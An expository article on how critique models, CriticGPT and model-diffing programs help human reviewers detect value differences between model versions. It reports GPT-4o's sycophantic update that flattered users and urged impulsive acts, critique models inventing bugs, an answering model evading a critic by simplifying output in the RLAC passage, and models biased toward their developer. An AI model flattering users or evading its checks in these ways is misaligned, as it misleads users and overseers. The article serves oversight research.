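# AI assistance for human reviewers comparing the values of two model versions

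## Why comparing the values of two model versions is hard

Companies often update their language models. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates in about a year to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Each update involves new training, which can change more than it was meant to. The new version may encourage risks where the old one advised caution, or refuse requests the old one accepted, even though nobody intended either change. Developers therefore need to know before a release whether the new version's values differ from the old one's.

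Providers update models under unchanged names, so users may not know that a model has changed, as Kaplan points out in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbot behaviour, compared two tests of ChatGPT-5 run through the same API. In August 2025 the model showed roughly ten times as many negative behaviours as positive ones, and by October the ratio had reversed. The August figures came from an earlier benchmark, so differences in set-up could explain some of the reversal. But GPT-4o scored about the same both times, which makes that less likely.

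To look for such changes, a developer can send the same prompts to both models of a version pair (usually an older and a newer version of one product) and have a human reviewer read the two answers to each prompt side by side. Many people already do this informally. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 volunteers, nearly all of them technical users. Some 82% had tried out models on their own prompts, and side-by-side comparison was one of the two most common methods. Asked how they judged the outputs, 92% named correctness, 59% clarity and 41% fit with their own work, none of which is a value. A reviewer who simply picks the better answer will probably judge qualities like these instead of whether the models' values differ.

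### What counts as a value difference

A value difference is a systematic difference in what two models favour, discourage, refuse or treat as important. It is distinct from a difference in ability, where one model gets more things right, and from a difference in style, where the two word things differently. The definition leaves open whether a model holds values in the way a person does. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), a study of real conversations with Anthropic's Claude models, also leaves this open. It defines a value as any normative consideration that appears to influence an answer to a subjective question, and infers values from patterns in the answers.

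In an invented example that shows all three kinds of difference, a user with £12,000 in savings wants to leave a steady job to open a bakery. The user asks how many months of rent the savings would cover at £1,500 a month, and whether to go ahead. The older version replies in two plain sentences that the savings would cover eight months and that a weekend market stall would be a safer first step. The newer version opens with "What a wonderful dream!", answers in bullet points, says the savings would cover ten months and urges the user to resign. The newer version's arithmetic error is a difference in ability, and its bullet points are a difference in style. The change from cautious to bold advice may reflect a difference in values.

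The difference in advice is only a candidate value difference, because either model might have given the opposite advice on another try. The three differences are also hard to separate. Ten months of rent makes the plan look safer than eight, so the bolder advice might result from the arithmetic error. The compliment could be a verbal habit or part of a general tendency to praise whatever the user proposes, which would be a value difference. Settling either question would take more prompts, including some where the arithmetic is trivial and some where the plan is plainly bad.

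When two model versions judge the same work differently, it can be hard to tell whether they differ in values or in ability. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) had older and newer versions of several models rate the same research papers for acceptance. In one condition, Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 95% of them and Opus 5.5 accepted 21%. Changing the instructions and the software around the model moved a given model's acceptance rate by at most 25 percentage points, while the gap between versions stayed between 43 and 79 points, so those changes don't explain the gap. But a developer cannot tell from the gap alone whether the newer version sets a higher bar (a difference in values) or notices more faults (a difference in ability).

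Values can also affect answers where a reader would not look for them. *Value Leakage* (2026) documents cases in which a model's values biased its answers, often with no sign of this in its written reasoning. On several tasks, Claude models were slightly biased towards their own developer, and across model families, more recent models generally showed less bias. A reviewer who does not realize that an estimate is biased will attribute the difference between the two versions to ability, or miss it.

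### Differences that lie in frequencies

Because a value difference is systematic, it is a property of many answers. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, build this into their measurement. They use questions that call for a judgment, such as whether a country should stop immigration, and leave out factual ones, such as what the current immigration rate is. Each model answers each question five times. Another model then estimates, for every answer, the probabilities that it supports, opposes or stays neutral on the topic. The model's value on a topic *T* is the average of those probabilities over all questions and answers:

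v(*T*) = average of [p(support), p(neutral), p(oppose)]

The drift between two stages of training is the later average minus the earlier one. In one small Llama model, training on a set of chatbot conversations raised the share of neutral answers on immigration by 0.38. Anyone who read a few dozen answers would notice a shift of that size. Differences between two releases of a finished product can be far smaller, and a single instance may seem insignificant. One example is the habit of mentioning goblins that OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces across several versions.

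Suppose that the rate of some behaviour, such as praising a bad plan, doubles from 1% of answers in the older version to 2% in the newer. A reviewer who reads 100 pairs of answers can expect one instance from the older version and two from the newer, a difference small enough to be easily obscured by chance. In roughly four such reviews out of ten, the older version would show at least as many instances as the newer one, and in about 13% the newer version would show none.

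Gan (2025), in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, gives the standard formula for the number of cases, *n*, that a comparison of two proportions needs from each group:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, z₁ is 1.96 for a 5% significance level (a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none), and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists). With rates of 1% and 2%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 answers from each version. At two minutes an answer, reading both sets would take one person nearly four working weeks.

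A hundred pairs are enough to detect a big change. In Gan's example, telling 30% from 50% takes about 93 cases per group. Small changes in rare behaviours take far more. Kaplan asks what to make of a study in which a model's rate of misaligned answers rises from 0.4% to 0.9%. By the same formula, detecting that rise reliably would take about 4,000 answers from each version.

These figures are calculated as if the two sets of answers were unrelated, but both versions get the same prompts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows that comparing two models question by question removes some of the noise if both tend to score high on the same questions. In his worked example, a correlation of 0.5 cuts the variance by a third, which would bring 2,300 down to about 1,500. The reduction would probably be smaller for a rare behaviour that appears in only some of a model's answers to the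 same prompt. Similar prompts increase the uncertainty. On a reading test where many questions share a passage, Miller found a margin of error three times as large as the one calculated by treating the questions as unrelated.

Many values appear in far fewer than 1% of answers. Huang and colleagues found 3,307 distinct values in about 308,000 subjective conversations, and three quarters of them each appeared in fewer than one in 2,500 conversations. Some are rare because their labels are narrow, such as "filial piety", and broader categories would be more common. Even so, a reviewer who reads 100 pairs of answers won't see most of the values a model might express. According to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), tests before release typically use hundreds to thousands of prompts, while deployed models handle billions a day. A behaviour that never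 appeared in testing can therefore still reach many users.

Collecting more answers does not help if the reviewer averages over the wrong things. Kaplan shifted the values of two small open models by training them on harmful medical advice. In a preliminary run across seven aspects of alignment, the overall score did not change, although the scores on two aspects clearly did. One model, after training on data that was three-quarters harmful, also looked unchanged when it reasoned before answering, but with reasoning switched off it was 30 percentage points less likely to turn down options that would expand its own resources or influence. Ordinary product updates may not have the same effects as this deliberate harmful training, but a reviewer still has to know which aspect to look at and in which setting.

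### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A value difference can pass a review that includes both quantitative tests and human reviewers, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-4o. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI's first statement on the episode. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began fully restoring the previous version.

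OpenAI's fuller account, published on 2 May, describes how the company tested the model before launch. It ran offline evaluations, which are sets of test prompts tried on a model before any user sees it. It ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and looking at their ratings and usage patterns. In-house experts also talked to the model in sessions that staff call "vibe checks".

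The offline evaluations of the new version of GPT-4o generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. But some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but no evaluation in the release process tracked it. OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' concerns because the users who tried it had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

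The testers seem to have mistaken a difference in values for a difference in style, which is easy to do when the value shows up as warmth and praise. The A/B test had a different weakness, since it measured whether people liked the answers, and people tend to like flattery. Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* describes a Stanford study in which 2,400 participants preferred the flattering answers and became more convinced that they were right. Training also favored answers that users liked, because the update had added a reward based on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the reward that had held sycophancy in check.

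This account comes from OpenAI itself, in hindsight and without figures, so outsiders cannot tell how strong the testers' concerns were or how often similar concerns had proved unfounded in earlier reviews. OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B tests look good, and to add evaluations for sycophancy. Those evaluations may not catch the next shift, which could be in something nobody has thought to measure.

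Even flattery remains hard to compare across versions. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* found users divided over whether newer versions flatter less or just less visibly. Its reporter ran five small tests. In one, he or she gave ChatGPT opposite opinions about social media in separate conversations. ChatGPT partly agreed with the first opinion and answered "Broadly, yes" to its opposite. That might be sycophancy or the model's actual position on social media, and five tests on the current product cannot show how it differs from an older one.

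### What an AI assistant might add

AI systems could help reviewers because they can read thousands of answers in the time a person needs for a few dozen. An assistant here is any AI system whose output the reviewer sees while judging. A critique model writes comments on the faults in an answer. A difference-finding program reads many answers from both versions and proposes descriptions of how they differ. An AI judge scores answers, or picks which of two shows more of a trait such as flattery or caution. In a side-by-side display, highlighting marks the passages that deserve the reviewer's attention.

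An AI assistant might reveal differences that reviewers would otherwise miss, but it might also replace their standards with its own, for instance through anchoring, where a first suggestion influences later judgments. Both can happen in the same review. If an assistant had told OpenAI's testers that the new GPT-4o flattered users more, it would have identified what made them uneasy. But if the assistant counted every kind word as flattery, the testers might have done the same, and their report would have correctly identified a change but misjudged its size.

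Most experiments on these tools concern tasks such as finding bugs, checking facts and labelling text, and for bugs and facts at least, somebody can usually establish the right answer. This is rarely possible for values. If a reviewer adopts the assistant's view of how much caution is proper, the reviewer may have learned something or may merely have deferred to it. To tell which, an experimenter needs an unaided baseline, the judgments reviewers make on the same answers without help. A planted difference, which the experimenter introduces on purpose, would also show whether the help led reviewers to something real.

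## Critique models that point out faults in an answer

A critique model takes a question and an answer and writes comments on the answer's faults. OpenAI built its first critique models to help the people who rate answers for training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer trains the first model to write answers that score highly. If the raters miss a fault, training may reinforce it. A critique model might also help a reviewer who compares the values of two versions to notice things they would otherwise miss, but most experiments have tested critique models on summaries and code.

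In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) built an early critique model at OpenAI by training a language model to imitate human-written critiques of short summaries. They then asked labellers to list as many faults in a summary as they could. Some labellers also saw up to eight machine-written critiques, which they could adopt with a click. Some summaries contained a subtle flaw planted by another labeller. Labellers who saw the critiques found this flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for those who did not.

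The people who had planted the flaws judged 71% of the assisted labellers' criticisms valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted labellers'. Because assisted labellers wrote more criticisms, the number of invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. Assisted labellers also gave lower marks, averaging 4.9 out of 7 on model-written summaries, compared with 5.6 without assistance. Reviewers comparing two model versions would therefore need to see critiques of both or of neither. Otherwise, the version with critiques would probably look worse for that reason alone.

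### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, moved from summaries to code and from imitation to RLHF. Their critique model, CriticGPT, belonged to the GPT-4 family. They made and used it in five steps:

1. Contractors edited code that ChatGPT had written so that it contained subtle bugs, and described each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. To keep the bugs difficult, they tried each one on an existing critique model and checked that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.
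2. The same contractors compared four critiques of the altered code, three by models and one based on their own description of the bug. They scored each from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it caught the planted bug, whether it missed other serious problems, whether it contained a nitpick or an invented problem, and how good it was overall.
3. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the overall rankings.
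4. OpenAI trained CriticGPT by reinforcement learning to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.
5. For each new answer, a search procedure generated many critiques and selected one.

The search makes the critique model begin each comment by quoting, or highlighting, a passage of the answer. It samples four continuations, keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, and extends each of them in four new ways. After four rounds there are 28 candidates, and the search picks the one with the highest total:

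total = reward model's score + *b* × number of highlighted passages

The bonus *b*, which is added for each highlight, determines how much the search favours longer critiques. Suppose one critique has a reward score of 2.0 and two highlights, and another has a score of 1.4 and four highlights. With a bonus of 0.2, the totals are 2.4 and 2.2, so the search picks the shorter critique. With a bonus of 0.5, they are 3.0 and 3.4, so it picks the longer one. The developer can therefore get longer lists of faults by raising the bonus, without any retraining.

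### Bugs caught and bugs invented

To measure how much CriticGPT helps reviewers, McAleese and colleagues had contractors review code with and without it. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each task. They could run the code and consult manuals. Contractors who had CriticGPT's help started with its critique already filled in on their form, and could keep, edit or delete it. They often deleted comments and less often added their own. Reviewers who start from a finished list may anchor on it and look less hard for what is missing.

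CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more planted bugs than unaided contractors did. McAleese and colleagues also tested naturally occurring bugs, which were errors by ChatGPT that an earlier rater had noticed. For these bugs, contractors compared critiques without knowing who had written them. They preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of unaided contractors in 62.8% of comparisons and to ChatGPT's in 62.7%. They preferred critiques by contractors working with CriticGPT to those by unaided contractors in 60.4%.

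CriticGPT's critiques contained invented bugs and nitpicks far more often than the contractors' did, and critiques by human-critic teams fell in between. The teams were about as thorough as CriticGPT alone, so the humans contributed mainly by removing some of the false alarms. According to OpenAI's announcement of CriticGPT, *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), trainers sometimes mislabelled answers after seeing an invented problem.

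McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a given bug and more likely to contain a false alarm. A high detection rate may therefore reflect better detection or only a longer list of claims, and signal detection theory offers a way to distinguish the two. McAleese and colleagues similarly attribute the contractors' poor performance mainly to their shorter reviews, and secondarily to gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs.

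False alarms would probably be harder to remove in a value comparison. A contractor who doubts a reported bug can run the code, but a reviewer told that an answer is "subtly manipulative" can only reread it with that description in mind.

### Answers once rated "flawless"

CriticGPT was trained almost entirely on code, but McAleese and colleagues also tested it on general ChatGPT training data. They had it critique answers that one contractor had rated "flawless". When a critique identified a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor found that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate replication without critiques, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers similarly poorly 6% of the time.

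The 24% refers only to answers that CriticGPT had flagged, while the 6% refers to "flawless" answers in general. If CriticGPT is any good at picking out weak answers, contractors would have marked down a larger share of the flagged ones even without reading its critiques. The two figures therefore don't show that critiques helped people find four times as many faults.

In an extreme case, this selection could account for the whole gap. If CriticGPT flagged a quarter of the answers, including every answer a second contractor would have marked down anyway, unaided contractors would mark down 6 of every 25 flagged answers, or 24%. Selection's true contribution is probably smaller, but the two percentages are not enough to tell how much smaller.

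The rest of the gap could come from detection, where a critique shows the contractor a fault they had overlooked. It could also come from persuasion, where the contractor marks down a sound answer because a fluent but mistaken critique convinces them that it is faulty. An experimenter could separate selection from these two effects by giving contractors the same flagged answers without the critiques. Separating detection from persuasion would require someone who can establish whether each reported fault is real. An expert could do this for many general questions, but there may be no one who can settle whether an answer is too permissive.

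The 24% also leaves out whatever CriticGPT failed to flag. *Counsel* (2026), a dataset of human verdicts on AI judges' criticisms, has the same limitation by design. Its annotators reviewed only records in which an AI judge had flagged an error, because checking the rest would have meant doing the whole evaluation themselves. Such data can show how often the flags are right, but give little indication of how many errors the judges miss. A developer who checks only the value differences that a critique model reports will likewise learn little about the ones it misses.

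### Choosing between two answers

Reviewers comparing two model versions have to compare two answers, and early critique models were poor at helping with this. Saunders and colleagues first tried to help labellers choose the better of two answers, and measured their accuracy against the combined judgment of five unaided people. Human-written critiques improved accuracy significantly, but the gains from model-written critiques were small enough to have been chance. The team dropped the set-up because detecting any effect took too much labelling.

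McAleese and colleagues had a similar problem with difficult programming puzzles. They showed contractors one solution that passed the puzzle's tests and one that failed, with critiques of both, and gave them 20 minutes to pick the right one without running any code. The critiques made no significant difference. The team suspects its critique model had too little computing power for bugs this subtle, so a stronger model might succeed.

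Comparing values is also difficult because a critique model can find faults in almost any answer. In the example of the would-be baker, it might object that the newer version urges the user to resign without mentioning the lost income, and that the older version discourages a reasonable ambition. Both objections could be fair. The reviewer would learn something about each answer from them, but not which version's advice is better or whether the difference would recur with other prompts. The critique model might also criticize the newer version's arithmetic error most strongly, which could lower the reviewer's opinion of its advice.

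OpenAI acknowledges in its announcement that the work covered only errors that someone can point to in one place, and that mistakes spread across an answer still need a solution. Value differences are often spread across many answers, so a critique model that sees only one cannot detect, for example, that the newer version compliments users twice as often.

### Why the planted bugs mattered

McAleese and colleagues planted bugs because they wanted a method for open-ended tasks, where no test gives the right answer. Someone judging a critique can check whether it mentions the planted bug. Contractors agreed much more about this than about whether a critique was thorough or contained nitpicks. They often disagreed about which of two critiques of ordinary ChatGPT code was better, but agreed more when the code contained a planted bug that came with a description.

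McAleese and colleagues also trained some critique models only on critiques of unaltered code, with no planted bugs. These models did far worse at catching both planted and natural bugs, though GPT-4 did the scoring and no human checked it. The team suspects that the reward model learned less from the contractors' rankings because the contractors disagreed more without a planted bug as a reference.

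There is normally no such reference for a value difference between two real versions. A developer could create one by instructing a model to be slightly more flattering or more cautious, and then reward critiques that identify the change. Contractors could agree on whether a critique had identified it. But the critique model might then learn to look only for the kinds of change that developers had planted. CriticGPT had a similar weakness without the search step, because it learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. A critique model trained on planted differences that did not include sycophancy might have missed it in GPT-4o, as OpenAI's evaluations did.

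McAleese and colleagues warn that critique models may remove some human biases but introduce new ones, and that new, consistent biases in the ratings could harm training. Random mistakes by different reviewers tend to cancel out over many answers, but a shared bias remains. When reviewers compare two versions, a critique model's bias does the most harm if the versions differ in the trait it misjudges. For example, suppose the new version is warmer and the critique model treats every warm phrase as flattery. Reviewers who rely on the critique model will then overstate how much more the new version flatters users. If the two versions are equally warm, the bias may largely cancel out.

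### What replaced CriticGPT

OpenAI's later code reviewer has superseded CriticGPT. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe a reviewer trained as part of GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, two of OpenAI's coding models. Trębacz also worked on CriticGPT, which the team says "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". The new reviewer can read the whole code repository and run programs. When the team gave GPT-5 these abilities, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 code changes a day from outside OpenAI.

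Trębacz and colleagues chose to miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. A comment is worth showing, in their account, if this quantity is high:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose that a correct comment saves 60 minutes, checking it takes 10, and a false alarm wastes another 20. A comment is then worth showing if it has more than a 37.5% chance of being correct. If checking takes 40 minutes, the threshold rises to 75%. Value differences take a lot of work to check, since confirming a small change in a rare behaviour can take thousands of answers. But catching a bad change before release can save far more than catching an ordinary bug. A developer who can automate the checking should probably accept more false alarms than Trębacz and colleagues did.

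At OpenAI, authors change their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This shows that engineers find many comments worth acting on, but an author may make a harmless change just to satisfy the reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk, because teams could start treating a review without comments as a guarantee of safety.

Other recent work trains critique models by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. In *RLAC* (2025), the critique model proposes a specific check, an outside validator tests whether the answer fails it, and both the critique model and the answering model learn from the outcome. When the critique model stopped learning, its checks became small variations of earlier ones. The answering model could then escape detection by writing simpler or shorter output instead of fixing its bugs. The same may happen with values if a developer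 trains each new version against the same fixed critique model. The criticised phrases could disappear while the tendency behind them remains.

*Critique-RL* (2025) reports that 93.3% of 600 sampled critiques were high quality, but the sample included only critiques that had already helped correct a wrong answer. *ReCrit* (2026) rewards critiques that lead a model to correct a wrong answer and penalises those that lead it to abandon a right one. This addresses the danger of persuasion directly, but only for science questions with fixed answers. The paper leaves open-ended tasks to future work because they require stronger judges.

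McAleese and colleagues also suggested that a single critique may be weaker than a longer exchange such as a debate, in which AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. The results for debate were less encouraging in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), which compared several kinds of AI help for people checking facts. When the assistant's verdict was right, most kinds made people significantly more accurate than they were unaided, but debate did not. Both experiments measured accuracy against known answers, so it is unclear whether a debate about values would bring judges closer to a sound view or just reward the better debater.

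### Critiques where no answer key exists

Two recent projects asked experts to judge critiques on questions that no test can settle. For *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) collected 951 critiques of arguments about ethics, decision theory, AI safety, politics and similar subjects. Raters scored each critique on qualities such as how central its target is to the argument, how well it attacks that target, and whether its claims are true. The idea is that people who disagree about whether utilitarianism is right may still agree on whether a particular objection to it is any good.

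To test this, between four and six people separately rated a subset of 52 critiques, then spent seven to eight hours discussing their differences. They resolved nearly all the large disagreements, ending within 0.3 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1. In one case, raters with opposite views on whether a critique's conclusion was correct still largely agreed on how strong the critique was. The three large disagreements that remained were about how to read a text, how compelling an intuition was, and whether the original argument had already allowed for the objection. The raters were a small group, most of whom had built the dataset, and reviewers with more varied backgrounds might agree less.

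This is encouraging for value comparisons, because two reviewers who disagree about how cautious a model should be might still agree that a critique misrepresents an answer. But reaching such agreement takes time, since a rater needed about 5 to 15 minutes for even a short argument and critique, before any discussion.

A critique can also sound convincing but be worthless. One text in the dataset claims to derive an "ought" from facts alone. It argues that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, that all her beliefs are true, and that Bertie therefore ought to marry Madeline. One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three human raters gave this critique an overall score of 0.05 or less, because that premise only describes a belief. The hidden "ought" is in the second premise. When Cooper and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 rate the same critique,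 it gave a score of 0.9, and a reviewer in a hurry might well make the same mistake.

Model-written critiques in the dataset were disproportionately weak, but this doesn't show how good such critiques usually are, because Cooper and colleagues deliberately picked many that were hard for AI judges to rate. GPT-5, the best judge they tested, came close to the expert raters, with an average error of 0.169 on the test subset, against 0.081 to 0.127 for the individual experts' first scores. The comparison somewhat favours the experts, because errors were measured against the average of their own final ratings.

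*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human criticisms of scientific papers. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers and from three AI models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The scientists judged 82% to 86% of the AI criticisms correct, compared with 92% of those from each paper's best human reviewer. Among correct criticisms, however, they rated the AI ones more significant. About 60% of GPT-5.2's criticisms were correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48% of those from the best human reviewer.

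The AI reviewers' most common weakness was misjudging how much a fault matters. In one case, GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper for not documenting its analysis fully enough for outsiders to reproduce it. The criticism was accurate, but the scientist who rated it called it irrelevant because CERN, the laboratory, normally keeps that material internal. A critique model for values could easily make similar mistakes. It might correctly identify a blunt prognosis in an answer to a patient but label it callous, though a doctor might consider it good practice.

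The AI reviewers' criticisms also overlapped more than the human reviewers' did. In 21% of the possible pairings of points from two AI reviewers, both points made the same criticism of the same part of a paper, compared with only about 3% for two human reviewers. A developer who runs three critique models therefore gets less variety than three people would provide, and agreement among the models is weaker evidence than it appears. The models still add something to a human panel, because about a quarter of their criticisms were ones that no human reviewer had raised, and the scientists judged 82% of those correct.

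Kim and colleagues used these ratings to build a benchmark for newer models, with an AI model doing the scoring. When GPT-5.4 was limited to five criticisms per paper, 94% of its criticisms were good, but it found only 27% of the good points humans had raised. With a limit of fifteen, it found 42%, and its criticisms were just as reliable. The trade-off that McAleese and colleagues observed is therefore not fixed. A cautious model may be able to make further sound criticisms, and a developer can test this by asking for more and checking the extra ones.

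When two scientists rated the same criticism, they agreed 86% of the time on whether it was correct, but only 60% of the time on how significant it was. The significance scale had three levels and the correctness scale had two, which makes agreement on significance harder. One standard correction for chance agreement preserves a large gap (0.82 against 0.44), while another removes it (0.28 against 0.31). It still makes sense to separate correctness from significance when a critique concerns values. Anyone can check whether the newer answer urges the would-be baker to resign without mentioning the lost income, but the reviewer should decide whether that makes the advice reckless. A developer could instruct the critique model to report only points that anyone can check, although its choice of which ones to report would still influence the reviewer.

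## Programs that list how two models' answers differ

A difference-finding program, unlike a critique model, can detect habits that show up only across many answers. It compares the two versions' answers to hundreds or thousands of prompts and returns a short list of hypotheses, most of the form "the new version does X more". Researchers call this model diffing, after the "diff" tools that show programmers which lines of a file have changed. Reviewers don't have to decide in advance what to look for, an advantage that might have helped with GPT-4o's sycophancy.

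### From answer pairs to hypotheses

*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) describes an early program of this kind. The program had GPT-4o read a few answer pairs at a time and propose qualities on which the two models differed, such as formality or friendliness. Two other AI models then read more pairs and judged which answer in each pair showed more of each quality. VibeCheck dropped any quality on which the judges hardly agreed or the models hardly differed. It then looked for more differences in the pairs whose answers it still couldn't tell apart.

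In comparisons of Llama 3 70B with models from other developers, the qualities that VibeCheck found could be used to tell which model had written which answer 80% of the time. One of these qualities concerned values, with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus commenting on ethics and limitations much more than Llama, which was more willing to give controversial answers. Two versions of one product are usually more alike than these models, so their differences should be harder to find.

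Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, revised this design. Their program starts with two models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts and works in five steps:

1. An AI model reads each prompt with its two answers and lists the differences, noting which model shows each one more strongly.
2. The program replaces the models' names with a placeholder and groups descriptions that mean similar things. "Model A is wordier" and "Model B is wordier" therefore end up in the same group.
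3. An AI model summarises each group as one hypothesis that someone could test.
4. The program counts which model the descriptions in the group pointed to. If neither model accounts for at least 65% of them, it discards the group.
5. An AI judge checks each hypothesis, first on the original answers and then on answers to 500 prompts that the program has not seen. The judge doesn't know which model the hypothesis names.

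Suppose the question from the would-be baker is one of the 1,000 prompts. The first step might produce "B opens with a compliment", "B uses bullet points" and "B urges the user to resign". If the newer version also urged other users to remortgage a house or buy shares with borrowed money, the program would probably group the descriptions of that advice with the third one. The hypothesis might then be "the new version encourages financial risks more". If only the baker got such advice, the program would have nothing to group that description with and would probably drop it.

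Another variant uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. A third "reader" model processes both models' answers, and the program picks out the features that are active in far more of one model's answers than the other's (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025, *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*).

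An AI model then labels these features and summarises them as hypotheses. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, having an AI model compare every pair of answers cost two to eight times as much as this method. They also looked for trends across five generations of OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, and found that each generation acknowledged trade-offs more often than the one before. That could be a difference in values, if the newer models give more weight to balance, or in ability, if they are better at identifying trade-offs.

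The first version of this method gave the reader model only the answers. Kempf and colleagues added the prompts, because a program that compares answers without their questions would miss many value differences. For example, "Yes, you should do it" means something very different after "Should I help my friend?" than after "Should I hurt my friend?"

### Frequency and accuracy

Kempf and colleagues describe each hypothesis with two numbers, both based on the 500 unseen prompts. For each pair of answers, the judge picks the answer that shows the behaviour more, or neither.

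frequency = pairs in which the judge picks either answer / all pairs

accuracy = pairs in which the judge picks the model that the hypothesis names / pairs in which the judge picks either answer

Suppose the hypothesis is that the new version encourages financial risks more than the old version does. The judge picks the new version in 34 pairs, the old version in 6 and neither in the other 460. The frequency is 40/500, or 8%, and the accuracy is 34/40, or 85%. An accuracy of 50% would mean the two versions show the behaviour equally often.

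Earlier work combined the two numbers by subtracting one model's share of the pairs from the other's. In the example, this gives 6.8% − 1.2%, or 5.6 percentage points. Kempf and colleagues object that the combined figure can hide the kind of difference. A behaviour that appears in 10% of pairs, always from the new version, scores 10 points. A behaviour that appears in every pair, and comes from the new version 55% of the time, also scores 10 points. The first might be a new refusal on one subject, and the second might be a slight change of tone everywhere. A developer would probably want to handle them differently.

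Small changes in rare behaviours are still hard to confirm. If the rate of praise for bad plans doubles from 1% to 2%, the 500 test pairs will contain about 5 instances from the old version and 10 from the new. The accuracy would be about 67%, but 15 coin tosses would match or beat that about 15% of the time. The program might also discard the group before testing it. Among the original 1,000 pairs, about 20 of 30 instances would come from the new version, which is barely above the 65% cut-off, so the share would often fall below it by chance.

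### Three tests

Kempf and colleagues tried both kinds of program on three pairs of models. In the first two pairs, one model had extra training meant to give it a particular behaviour, so the researchers knew what the programs should find.

The first was a small Qwen model trained on risky financial advice. The program that directly compares answers reported that this model gives "advice that is unethical, dangerous, or harmful". The judge found a difference of this kind in 17 pairs (a frequency of 3.4%) and picked the altered model in all of them (an accuracy of 100%). The sparse autoencoder variant also found the harmful advice, but described it as overly confident or simplified solutions. The direct program also found that the altered model's answers were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens (words or parts of words) compared with 496.

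The second was a Gemma model trained to assume that the user is a woman. Neither program detected this assumption. Both instead reported real side effects of the training, such as shorter answers and repetitive text.

To find out why, Kempf and colleagues first confirmed that the Gemma model does assume a female user when someone asks what to wear to a wedding. But an AI model rated only 57 of the 1,000 prompts as likely to reveal the assumption. When the researchers collected 200 answers to each of those 57 prompts from both the altered and the original model, fewer than 7% of either model's answers assumed a female user, with no significant difference between the two. These prompts didn't bring out the altered model's tendency to assume a female user, so a better program reading the same answers would probably have missed it too.

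The AI judge was also inconsistent. Two answers about packing for Morocco recommended modest clothing, "especially for women", in nearly the same words. The judge decided that only one of them assumed a female user. Many value differences depend on similarly fine distinctions, such as whether a warning is considerate or condescending.

The third test compared two real versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the stable release and a newer preview. Both programs reported that the preview used more tables. The researchers confirmed this by counting tables, which appeared in 0.7% of the stable version's answers and 13.9% of the preview's. The stable version had a more conversational, narrative style.

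This test is the most like a developer's own comparison, and the differences Kempf and colleagues report from it are in format and style. The hypotheses were also less accurate, averaging 63% for the direct program and 72% for the sparse autoencoder variant, compared with more than 87% for both programs in the first two tests. The two versions may have had no important value differences, or the prompts may not have revealed them.

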